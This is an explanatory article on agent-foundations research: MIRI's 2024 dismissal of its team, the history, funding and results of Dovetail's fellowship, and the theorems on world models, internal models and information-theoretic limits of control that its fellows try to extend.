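# Agent-foundations fellowships and conferences founded since 2023

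## What agent foundations is and what had closed by 2024

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how idealised or very capable ones would behave. An agent, loosely, is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a company. The field developed among people who worried about artificial intelligence (AI) and expected machines to become far smarter than humans. They wanted to know beforehand how such machines would reason and what would happen to their goals, but found no existing theory of agents that answered these questions. Researchers work mainly with definitions and theorems, and do little or no experimental work on current AI models.

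The field is young enough that its members disagree about what belongs in it. In *About this wiki*, an introduction to the work of his research group Dovetail, Alex Altair calls it "pre-paradigmatic" and thinks most researchers would accept very few statements about it without changes. The three questions below give a fair idea of the work, though another researcher might well have picked others.

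### Three questions about agents

The textbook definition of an agent can't distinguish agents from other systems, because every system satisfies it. It says that an agent assigns a number, its utility, to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a system has policy $\pi$, the rule that fixes what it does after each possible sequence of events. We can define a utility function that equals 1 if every action the system takes is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The system is certain to score 1, the maximum, so even a rock counts as a perfect maximiser of utility. A better definition has to add something, perhaps about what goes on inside the system. A lookup table could play the same chess moves as a player who plans ahead, but many people would hesitate to call the table an agent. One line of work therefore tries to prove that any system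 that does well enough on some test of performance must have a certain internal structure, such as a world model, which is information inside the agent from which an observer could predict how its environment behaves. Researchers call these results selection theorems.

The second question is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Textbook models place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game. It receives observations, chooses actions, and can hold a complete model of the game. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it can't hold a complete model, and any model it does build has to include its own next decision. This causes trouble even in simple cases. Suppose a program with access to its own source code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs of a pair of statements, "if I take the five, I get $x" and "if I take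 the ten, I get $y", and acts on the first pair it proves.

If the program first finds a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", it takes the five. The claim about the ten is then true only because the program did not take the ten, since logic counts every "if" statement with a false condition as true. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and the program can prove this too. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. The bad proof therefore exists, and a program that finds it first will take the five even though the ten is worth more.

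Finally, there is the question of whether an agent that rewrites itself keeps its goals. Researchers call this the tiling problem, after a pattern that repeats from one tile to the next. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, describes it as the question of when an agent will preserve desirable properties, above all safety, when it can modify itself, and more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. The problem is easier if the agent only copies itself. But the new version may be cleverer than the old one, which then cannot predict it in detail and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals.

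Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too. An agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe may want to hand over to a successor with the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But the successor uses the same proof system, so the agent would have to prove its own system trustworthy, which a consistent system cannot do in general. The agent can prove a weaker system trustworthy, but then each successor needs a weaker system than the one before. Demski looks for conditions under which an agent can still trust its successor. The successor might change nearly everything about itself and keep only the properties that matter for safety.

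### Theory without experiments

Unlike agent foundations, most technical work on AI safety now studies existing language models. Researchers probe a model's internals, test it for bad behaviour, or retrain it and see what changes. Altair (2025) explains why he does not do this kind of work in *Agent foundations*, an essay posted in August 2025. He wants to understand powerful agents, which do not exist yet and which he thinks are too dangerous to build just to study, and he thinks today's models do not display what he wants to understand. He also does not think he lacks data, because people already know the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms but have not worked out what follows from them. He models his approach on the theory of computation. Alan Turing did not need experiments for his 1936 paper, and theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum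 computer. Altair speaks only for himself, and he welcomes experiments by people who ask other questions.

A commenter who does not work on AI safety wrote a reply longer than the essay. The commenter argued that experiments are needed to find out whether a mathematical framework describes something real, and that the great majority of elegant mathematics never describes anything practical. Humans and current models are both somewhat agentic, and both can be studied. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous machine. The commenter also suspected that computation was a lucky case, since many other intuitive ideas have not been formalised as neatly.

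Another reader of *Agent foundations* responded by listing concepts that came from thinking, including Einstein's on simultaneity, Szilard's on Maxwell's demon, and Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic replied that such ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested them, which seems right for the examples from physics. Turing machines are the better precedent for Altair because mathematicians accepted the definition without experiments. But they support his case only if agency can be defined as precisely as computation, and nobody has yet produced such a definition.

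Agent foundations is one part of theoretical alignment, the set of mathematical approaches to making AI systems do what their makers intend. Other parts start closer to the AI systems people actually train. Three bodies of theory, some closer to agent foundations than others, come up so often at the field's conferences that a newcomer needs to know them to understand the programme.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different parameter settings in a neural network give the same function. The geometry of those redundant settings affects how well the network generalises to unseen data. The learning coefficient measures the redundancy, and a low value roughly means a simple solution.

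Computational mechanics, a field that came out of physics, studies the smallest set of internal states needed to predict a random process as well as possible. It groups together all pasts that lead to the same forecast, and each group is one state of the ideal predictor. Alignment researchers use it to study whether language models, which are trained largely to predict the next piece of text, represent those states internally.

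A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once it is known, and that an observer can recover from each part alone. If a coin of unknown bias is flipped two thousand times, the bias is very nearly a natural latent for the two halves of the record. Once the bias is known, the first thousand flips provide no information about the second thousand. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias.

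One question behind natural latents is whether an AI would use the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, who works on natural latents, guessed in 2024 that this was a central difference between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the dangers of superhuman AI. He thought Yudkowsky expected an AI's abstractions to be unlike ours. Yudkowsky replied that he did expect similar abstractions for prediction, according to MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter*.

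### MIRI gives up its team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published that newsletter. MIRI was the main organization working on agent foundations for a decade. In announcing a new research group called Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake said that MIRI had the most experience in agent foundations research, apart from individuals working alone.

Malo Bourgon's (2024) *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January soon after he became chief executive, describes MIRI's earlier changes of course. The founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to the alignment problem. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013. From 2017 it put its main effort into a different,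 engineering-heavy programme, which Nate Soares, then one of MIRI's leaders, said in December 2020 had "largely failed". Agent foundations work continued through 2021 and 2022 with smaller-scale support.

MIRI's January 2024 update ranked policy first, communications second as a means to it, and research third. Bourgon gives two reasons. First, MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was nine years away and the mean 14.6. Second, politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had foreseen, so an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work looked a little less hopeless. In the update's notes, one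 person at MIRI disagreed with the ranking, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could supply theoretical frameworks for regulators.

Neither this update nor the next announcement said that the team would leave. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding its research staff, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* still promised support for "various technical research programs". MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had become steadily more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving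 the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funds. They praised the team's work but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

Demski, who was on the team, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" it. When he wrote on 8 August, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process and then on grant and job applications. He opened a page for small monthly donations and planned to keep working on tiling. He also wanted to work in the open from then on, because MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out and, he thought, had slowed the research by depriving it of feedback.

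Money does not seem to have forced the decision. On 2 December MIRI (2024) projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, against spending of $5.6 million in 2024. But it was hiring for communications and governance, and it did not know how many of its alignment research donors would fund that work. In the same update, MIRI repeated the argument about time more strongly, writing that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This criticism concerns the research's speed and does not address its quality. A MIRI employee answering donors' questions under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the team "a slam dunk at the time", and stressed that this was a personal opinion.

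### A dialogue about what held the field back

Some people had seen the need for a broader base before MIRI let its team go. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a written conversation between Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott, appeared on the forum LessWrong in late 2023. Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship organisation now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), and the other two were researchers in the area. The three took the value of the field for granted and asked how to strengthen it. They also used the term "agent foundations" to cover more than the decision theory and logic of what they called "old-school MIRI-type" work.

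MacDermott thought too few people were working on the problem. He argued that most accounts of how AI might go wrong involve agents with unwanted goals, that existing formal theories of agency do little to help, and that too little work had gone into better theories for anyone to call the task hopeless. He wanted many people from different disciplines to try, and wondered whether the field should start to look like an ordinary academic one. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that alignment drew on a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, and that its young recruits spent much of their energy redoing existing work. He argued that progress often comes from small groups that build up specialised knowledge over many years and seem opaque to outsiders, so funders should act like venture capitalists and back a broad range of very specific bets. He also asked whether the name "agent foundations"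 was cursed, with "agent mechanics" as one alternative. Ammann wanted several disciplines to work on the same questions, in regular contact with each other and with applied alignment research.

She then asked what the others would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS". In MATS, a large training programme, senior alignment researchers supervise beginners. In his version, a junior person who knew the alignment literature would work for an established academic in a field such as information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection to alignment. Ammann doubted that the programme should centre on the juniors. She thought that senior people rarely answer open calls and that workshops, conferences and personal networks would find them more reliably. MacDermott also thought the subject lacked an introduction respectable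 enough for an academic to use in justifying a project, and had suggested a course. Gietelink Oldenziel liked the idea because he thought academics come for ideas, not money. He would look for people who cared about alignment, believed in theory and accepted that large language models had arrived.

Readers complained, with some justification, that *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* discussed grants and mentoring but hardly touched on technical problems. One asked how anybody could be interested in the field without a view on which problems were interesting, and one of the three contributors agreed. Ammann had also warned about researchers who enjoy the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. One reader wanted more such people, arguing that nobody yet knows the basic concepts and that Darwin and Shannon began with open-ended curiosity. Another compared the field to climate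 science, which people may enter to limit the harm from climate change, though their daily work is to understand the climate. On that view, agent-foundations researchers study how having goals works and how stable goals are, and leave the question of what humans want to others.

Several programmes have since taken up parts of this list. Gietelink Oldenziel went on to organise ILIAD, a yearly conference in Berkeley that first met in 2024. The organisation behind it, Iliad, promotes applied mathematics in AI alignment. Dovetail's fellowship also began in 2024, and the Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh followed in 2025. In 2026, Iliad began a month-long course alongside its research fellowships, and the AFFINE seminar started near Prague.

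## Dovetail's fellowship: how it selects, pays and supervises

Dovetail's fellowship grew out of a project that Altair ran in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams of newcomers work under a research lead. He had more research problems than he could work on himself and wanted to find out whether he could lead other people through them. His team worked on the agent structure problem, the question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Altair did not pay the participants, and they spent most of the three months getting up to speed, which left little time for research.

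Altair funded his next attempt with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes small grants. In September 2024 he advertised for someone to do research with him. The job was remote and paid $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months, with a decent chance of an extension. Altair thought the rate was close to a graduate student's pay, and that work on a big abstract problem has diminishing returns after about 20 hours a week. He put his own mathematics at the level of a second-year graduate student and was happy to take on someone who knew more.

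### Fourteen applications and four fellows

Applicants filled in a form, had a 20-minute conversation with Altair, and then discussed possible projects in an hour-long interview. Next they wrote a detailed proposal, for which Altair paid them $200, and discussed it with him in a final interview. Dovetail kept the paid proposal in its 2025 and 2026 rounds. The proposal seems a sensible test, because a fellow's work also tends to begin with a loose idea that somebody has to turn into a precise mathematical question.

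Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, according to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). One participant from the camp project also joined automatically. Some of those he rejected had no real interest in agent foundations, had interests too far from his own, or lacked the mathematics. Others were too advanced for him to help. He noticed that some applicants already belonged to the agent foundations or LessWrong community, while others seemed to be applying to anything connected with AI. He suspected that these people had seen the advertisement in the larger Slack workspaces where he posted it. The applicants' quality still impressed him, and he wished he had more money to give out.

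Dovetail's *Contributors* lists the four fellows. José Pedro Faustino and Dalcy Ku were undergraduates, at the University of São Paulo and Harvard, and Daniel C was taking a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Alfred Harwood had a PhD in physics from University College London, where he had worked on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. Harwood was probably the fellow who came from the camp, since only his biography mentions it.

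### What the $60,000 paid for

Altair published his spending up to mid-February 2025, when the first three months were over.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for the four fellows | about $24,000 |
| Website | $2,600 |
| Logo and illustrations | $800 |
| Copy-editing of posts | $240 |
| Running the closing talks and editing the videos | $200 |
| Left over | about $32,000 |

The fellows' pay covered about 1,000 hours of research, or roughly six full-time weeks each. Altair let them choose their hours, and they worked fewer than he had budgeted for, which left more money for an extension. He planned to continue the fellowship for another four months (three, according to a footnote) and expected this to bring total spending to about $60,000.

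The figures do not include a salary for Altair, who did not think the question of his own pay had a clear answer. LTFF had allowed him to keep the whole grant as salary, and he received it in his personal bank account and declared it as income. But he had also paid one of the future fellows out of his own pocket before the grant arrived. If the extension cost what he expected, he would have led the group for about seven months without taking anything from the grant.

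Altair had also looked for contractors to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. He wanted proofs of two theorems the group studied, the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem, which state roughly that a system that controls something well must contain a model of it. Plenty of people were interested, but he soon concluded that the work would cost far more than it was worth to him.

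Besides advertising, Altair wanted the website to define the group by a research agenda rather than by himself or a particular set of people. He chose the name Dovetail during this first fellowship. He also wrote a wiki to explain the agenda, because applicants and grant-makers need different details. He thought it should be about twice as long.

### Supervising four projects at once

Altair let each fellow choose the project that interested them most, and all four chose different ones. He came to regret this, because the fellows had less reason to collaborate and he could not keep up with the technical side of four projects, even those he had suggested. He thought some fellows would have been equally happy with other topics, so he could have had more of them work together. The weekly group meeting did not make up for this, since the fellows mostly gave brief updates from which the others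 learned little about the mathematics. Altair wished he had asked everyone to present their project properly a few weeks in.

Other arrangements worked better. He set up a Discord server and invited several outside researchers, and it became so busy that he stopped following every conversation. The fellows began meeting on their own initiative to read papers and textbooks together, including John Wentworth's posts on natural latents and a textbook on singular learning theory. They closed the term with an online event, where the talks reflected how much their projects differed. *Dovetail’s agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* lists Daniel C on the building blocks of ontologies, Harwood on whether agent-like behaviour generalises, and Ku on selection theorems.

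Altair concluded that bringing new people up to speed takes about three months, the entire planned length of the fellowship. He had seen the same thing at the camp, but had hoped that people more invested in agent foundations would need less time. He still thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend, and that another few months with the same people would give a much better chance of results.

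He wrote frankly about whether he should be leading anyone. In his favour, people kept inviting him to conferences and chose to spend their time in his groups, and their anonymous feedback was almost all positive. He gave this limited weight because he had repeatedly seen others attract money and followers and, in his opinion, use both poorly. He also counted his research record against himself, writing, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He still thought he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers, and moved slightly towards doing only that.

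### Explainers, small results and no papers

The first fellows wrote eight posts on LessWrong. Four explained existing research, two presented small original results and two described ideas the fellows had not yet formalised. Ku also wrote three shorter pieces. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes summaries of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, and a detailed walk through the proof in a paper that shows why robust agents learn causal models of the world. The original work includes a version of the good regulator theorem for a regulator with imperfect information about its surroundings.

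Altair values explainers for their own sake. He thinks academics have incentives to write papers in ways that make them harder to understand, and that a newcomer to a subject is well placed to explain it. Writing also exposes gaps in the writer's understanding. He admitted that a good explainer takes a long time to write and that this may have led to fewer new results.

None of the four produced a paper. Altair thinks the AI safety community around LessWrong is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, but he said there were no results to publish yet and that a paper written from the existing material would mostly waste its readers' time. He knew of comparable programmes whose participants wrote papers within three months, but thought most of them had one of two advantages. Some projects were experimental, so the team could train a small model, test a hypothesis on it and write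 up the outcome even if the hypothesis failed. Others had a leader, such as a professor with a laboratory, who had already done enough research to give participants smaller pieces to work on. He thought agent foundations had neither advantage and took longer.

He also attributed part of it to his own lack of skill, since he could think of researchers who had reached results like the ones he wanted in three months. His aim was to get results, and he would gladly turn them into papers afterwards, but he was open to the argument that trying harder to publish would lead to more results.

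Another, simpler explanation is that the fellows had too little time. About 1,000 hours is half a working year for one person, and they spent much of it learning the field. Even an experienced mathematician might produce little in their first six months in a new subject.

### The 2025 round and a second leader

Harwood went from fellow to joint leader. In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the project under Harwood's name. With this money he and Altair advertised for a group of roughly four to six people, with applications open until 15 September.

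Dovetail (2025) offered £36,000 a year for full-time work, or about £6,900 for the ten weeks of the basic fellowship. Fellows could work anywhere from half to full time, and some could stay for a year. The group was again remote, although the leaders especially wanted people in the UK. They promised regular one-on-one check-ins and two to five meetings a week, with fewer for anyone who found meetings disruptive. Every fellow had to produce some kind of write-up at the end, and about once a quarter the group would publish something from those who stayed on.

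The selection steps were the same as in 2024, with £200 paid for a proposal that should take six to ten hours. Harwood and Altair would consider anyone from an enthusiastic undergraduate to a postdoctoral researcher, inside or outside academia. They wanted applicants who could begin research at the level of graduate mathematics but did not ask for experience in the field, explaining that "No one is an expert in agent foundations".

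At least seven fellows took part in the cohort that began around November 2025. The table lists the talks that *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* schedules for January and February 2026.

| Fellow | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago Cifuentes | Which agents must contain a world model | Paper; talk |
| Léo Cymbalista | Computational mechanics | Explainer, nearly complete in early 2026; talk |
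| Winter Cross | Structure that robust policies have in common | Talk |
| Margot Stakenborg | What a world model is, and whether AI systems converge on one | Two posts; talk |
| Guillermo Martin | When a reward signal can express a goal | Talk; digest planned |
| Vardhan | Which agents a machine with finite memory can describe | Short report; longer post planned |
| Robert Adragna | What the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes about the world | None confirmed |

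Adragna studied the hypothesis that different minds will tend to form the same concepts because the world itself favours those concepts. Dovetail does not seem to expect its fellows to agree about this. Stakenborg argues against the hypothesis, saying that physics has no single list of what exists, only theories for different scales that do not fit together smoothly. In her abstract in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, she argues that AI systems resemble each other because people trained them on similar data. An earlier post from the group also rejects the hypothesis.

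The projects were closer in topic than those of the first cohort. Cifuentes and Stakenborg worked on world models, Cymbalista hoped to use computational mechanics to look for them in agents, and Cross and Vardhan described agents as finite-state machines. But the fellows still worked on separate projects. Dovetail also planned a week-long retreat in London in late March 2026 for five or six people to get to know each other and exchange ideas. In *Operations Contractor*, Dovetail sought somebody to book a house and arrange the meals, but it is unconfirmed whether the retreat took place.

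### A paper after three months

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) did what Altair had thought so difficult. The preprint is dated 4 February 2026, about three months after Cifuentes joined. He is its only author, and a footnote lists Dovetail as his affiliation and ARIA as his funder. The paper contains no experiments.

The starting point was a theorem, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Harwood and Altair had suggested in their advertisement that a fellow might find a more plausible set of goals from which the same conclusion follows. Cifuentes proved that conclusion for a much smaller and simpler set, and extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything around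 them.

So agent foundations research can sometimes produce something worth publishing within three months. Altair's point about professors with laboratories holds up better. Cifuentes had no such professor, but Richens and colleagues had already supplied the definitions, a proof and some assumptions that someone could try to remove. Cifuentes writes that his proof for agents that act at random follows the same strategy as theirs. He also wants to find a more general definition of a world model. That may well take longer than three months, as Altair estimated, because nobody has laid out that problem in the same way.

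A good starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because Altair had offered the first cohort similar projects, such as extending a published theorem in information theory from one time step to many, and no paper came of them. Cifuentes may have been quicker or better prepared, or a second supervisor may have helped, but it is hard to tell from one paper among at least seven fellows. Most of the others produced explainers, posts and talks, some with small theorems, much as the first cohort had.

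People outside the field have at least noticed the paper. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a study of language models as world models for AI agents, cites it. A single citation is weak evidence of influence, but Dovetail's earlier work was mostly in blog posts, which machine-learning researchers are less likely to find or cite.

### The 2026 round

Dovetail opened another round in spring 2026, with applications due by 17 May. Fellows had to live in the UK and have the right to work there. Dovetail attributed this to its funding conditions, and ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) does normally require most of a project's spending and staff time to be in the UK. The advertisement, which the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried in a bulletin on 22 April, asked for strong mathematical research ability but did not require experience in AI safety.

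Dovetail (2026) raised its pay offer sharply, to £30 an hour, equal to £62,400 a year or £12,000 for ten full-time weeks. (The entry for *Research Fellowship (2026)* on the Effective Altruism website gives £36,000, but AI wrote that description and the figure matches the previous year's.) Dovetail still paid applicants £200 to write a proposal, but Harwood and Altair no longer interviewed them about it.

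The timetable was also tighter. Fellows had to start by 1 June and finish by mid-August, and Dovetail mentioned an extension only if funding allowed. Dovetail estimates in its advertisements that fellows need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. That would leave four weeks for research, or none if it took the three months Altair had earlier estimated. The short term mattered less in 2025, when the ten weeks served as a trial for a job that could last a year.

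Harwood and Altair made it easier for fellows to start quickly by publishing one-page descriptions of several problems that already had a precise mathematical form, and by naming world models as a running theme. They also changed what they told fellows to expect. In 2025 they wrote that results seem to take longer than ten weeks, and in 2026 they changed "results" to "big results". It is unclear whether the changes worked, because the names of the 2026 fellows and anything they produced are still unconfirmed as of early October.

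## The theorems Dovetail's fellows try to extend

Most of the fellows' projects start from the question of what must be inside a system that reliably achieves its goals. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post from the first cohort, gives the intuition that an agent able to steer an outcome despite all sorts of disturbances must have learned how the world produces that outcome. Turning this into a theorem requires defining "success" and "model", and the result depends heavily on those definitions. The fellows mostly start with other people's theorems and try to weaken the assumptions or strengthen the conclusions.

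### The internal model principle

The internal model principle comes from control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives its standard cases. A controller can cancel a constant disturbance exactly only if it contains an integrator, a component that can hold a steady output with no input. It needs an oscillator of the same frequency to cancel a regular vibration. The controller needs these components because its error signal is zero when control is perfect, yet it must still produce the right output.

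Suppose a pump has to cancel a small tide in a dock. The tide goes through four stages, low, middle, high and middle again, and to match it the pump must run at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 1. The pump's only sensor measures how far the water is from the right level. Once the pump is in step with the tide, the sensor always reads zero, so the pump's own machinery has to produce the changes in speed. Its internal state must include more than the current speed, because speed 1 is followed by 2 at one point in the cycle and by 0 at another. The pump therefore needs at least four internal states, one for each stage of the tide, which must follow each other in the same order as the stages.

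The general theorem, which the control theorist W. M. Wonham developed, works the same way. Dovetail's Alfred Harwood explains it in *The Internal Model Principle*. Let $x$ be the joint state of controller and environment, $\gamma(x)$ the controller's part of it, and $\alpha$ the rule that moves the joint state forward one step. Assume that the joint state stays within a set of good states, and add two conditions:

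- Within the good set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Two joint states count as different only if they sooner or later lead to different controller states.

Now suppose that two joint states in the good set have the same controller state. By the first condition, the controller will go through the same sequence of states from both. By the second, they must then be the same joint state. So each controller state goes with exactly one joint state, and there is a rule $\alpha_W$ for the controller alone with

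$$\alpha_W(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x)).$$

The controller has a model only in the sense that anyone who watched the controller could work out what the environment was doing.

A reader of Harwood's post complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood mostly agreed, but added that Wonham and his co-authors also claim that real controllers satisfy the theorem's assumptions when they are doing their job. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) points out that some do not, because under constant noise a controller has to keep reacting, so its next state can't depend on its present state alone. Engineers also need some such assumption to get a theorem at all. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag gives the example of a system whose output is zero whatever the input, which regulates perfectly but contains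 no model of anything. He calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

Harwood wanted to turn the principle into a selection theorem showing that any system that steers the world towards good states must contain a world model. He explains why this is hard in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*. Under the principle's definition of a model, two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, are models of each other. But breaking the Brighton clock doesn't affect the Aberystwyth one, whereas an agent's model should change when the world does.

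Another of his examples comes from the philosopher Imran Thobani. The day's first wave either throws a radioactive rock high up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays where the wave leaves it. High and low waves alternate every hour. The rock's position shows which kind came first, and its decaying radioactivity shows how many hours have passed. Together they give the present state of the waves, so by the theorem's definition the rock models the sea. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Thobani concludes that the principle provides no evidence that agents need internal models. He thinks a real model has to make predictions that represent the thing it models, and that the system must be able to use those predictions.

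Harwood also notes that the theorem covers only what happens inside the good set. An agent has to get there first, so it needs a model of the bad states too. He still considers the proof correct, and he likes that the definition has the controller match how the environment changes as well as its present state. His post didn't produce a new theorem, but it gave the group a fairly exact list of what a better one would need. Another fellow, José Pedro Faustino, explained the mathematics in two parts, starting with a simplified version in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*.

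### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Harwood contrasts the internal model principle with a theorem about controllers that do observe the world. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd asked how much a controller's observations can help it to reduce uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin whose result is known. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

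$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

The left side is the entropy a controller can remove from a system when it looks before acting. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most it could remove without looking. The mutual information, $I(X;C)$, is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system's state $X$. Each of these bits therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

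Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a controller that can keep a bit or flip it. Neither action makes a fair bit more predictable, so a controller that can't see the bit can't reduce its entropy. A controller that sees the bit perfectly can flip it if it is 1 and leave it if it is 0, which reduces its entropy from one bit to zero.

Now suppose that the sensor gives the wrong reading 10% of the time. After a reading, the remaining uncertainty about the bit is

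$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the sensor provides $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of information. If the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, the bit ends up as 0 unless the sensor was wrong. It is then 1 with probability 0.1 and has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The controller has removed 0.531 bits, exactly the most that the bound allows.

The result depends on which actions are available. If the controller could set the bit to 0, it would remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor. In a chaotic system, however, every available action may add uncertainty. If even the best action chosen without sensing adds one bit per step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the entropy from rising.

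The bound can be proved by grouping the cases by what the controller has observed. Within each group, the controller takes one fixed action, as a blind controller would, so it can't remove more entropy than the best blind reduction, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. The groups start with an average of $H(X) - I(X;C)$ bits of entropy. Mixing them back together can't bring the final entropy below the groups' average, so at least $H(X) - I(X;C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}$ bits remain. The best blind reduction has to cover every possible starting distribution, because a blind action may work better on one of these groups than on the original system. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, makes this condition explicit.

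In its 2025 advertisement, Dovetail suggested that a fellow extend the theorem to several time steps, or replace the change in entropy with a change in utility. The reason for using utility is that a controller that reliably sets the bit to the wrong value removes all the entropy but achieves nothing.

The noisy sensor shows how memory can matter over several steps. Suppose the controller gets a fresh reading at each step, with independent errors, and has no memory. After the first step, the bit is wrong 10% of the time. If the next reading is a 1, it is as likely to be a sensor error as to be correct, so flipping the bit doesn't help. The error stays at 10% however many steps the controller takes. A controller with memory could leave the bit alone for two steps, take a third reading and go with the majority. It would then be wrong only 2.8% of the time, leaving about 0.18 bits of entropy.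 Success over several steps can therefore depend on what the controller stores, which is the sort of conclusion a selection theorem needs.

Other researchers have already made some progress in both directions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results about the physical entropy of a system under repeated control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of costs. A fellow who took on the problem would first have to work out how much these results leave open. The closest work from the first cohort is Harwood's version of the good regulator theorem, which also concerns entropy.

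The Touchette–Lloyd bound requires the controller to have information about the present state, but not about how one state leads to the next, so calling this information a "model" would be generous. In the internal model principle, the controller matches the world's changes without responding to anything. Harwood thought it would be interesting to combine the two.

### World models from an agent's choices

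In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a definition closer to what most people mean by a model. Their world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the world moves to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Anyone with the complete list could simulate the environment.

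They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and does not act at random. It can pursue goals made up of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and goals that it can satisfy in more than one way. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one.

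The proof is a way of getting the probabilities out of the agent by offering it choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and we want to find this number by watching a robot that already copes well with the door. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then try the door ten times and open it at most $k$ times;
- press a red button, then try the door ten times and open it more than $k$ times.

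The robot has unlimited time between tries and can't influence whether a push succeeds. It can only bet on the more likely result, and the first button it presses reveals its bet.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

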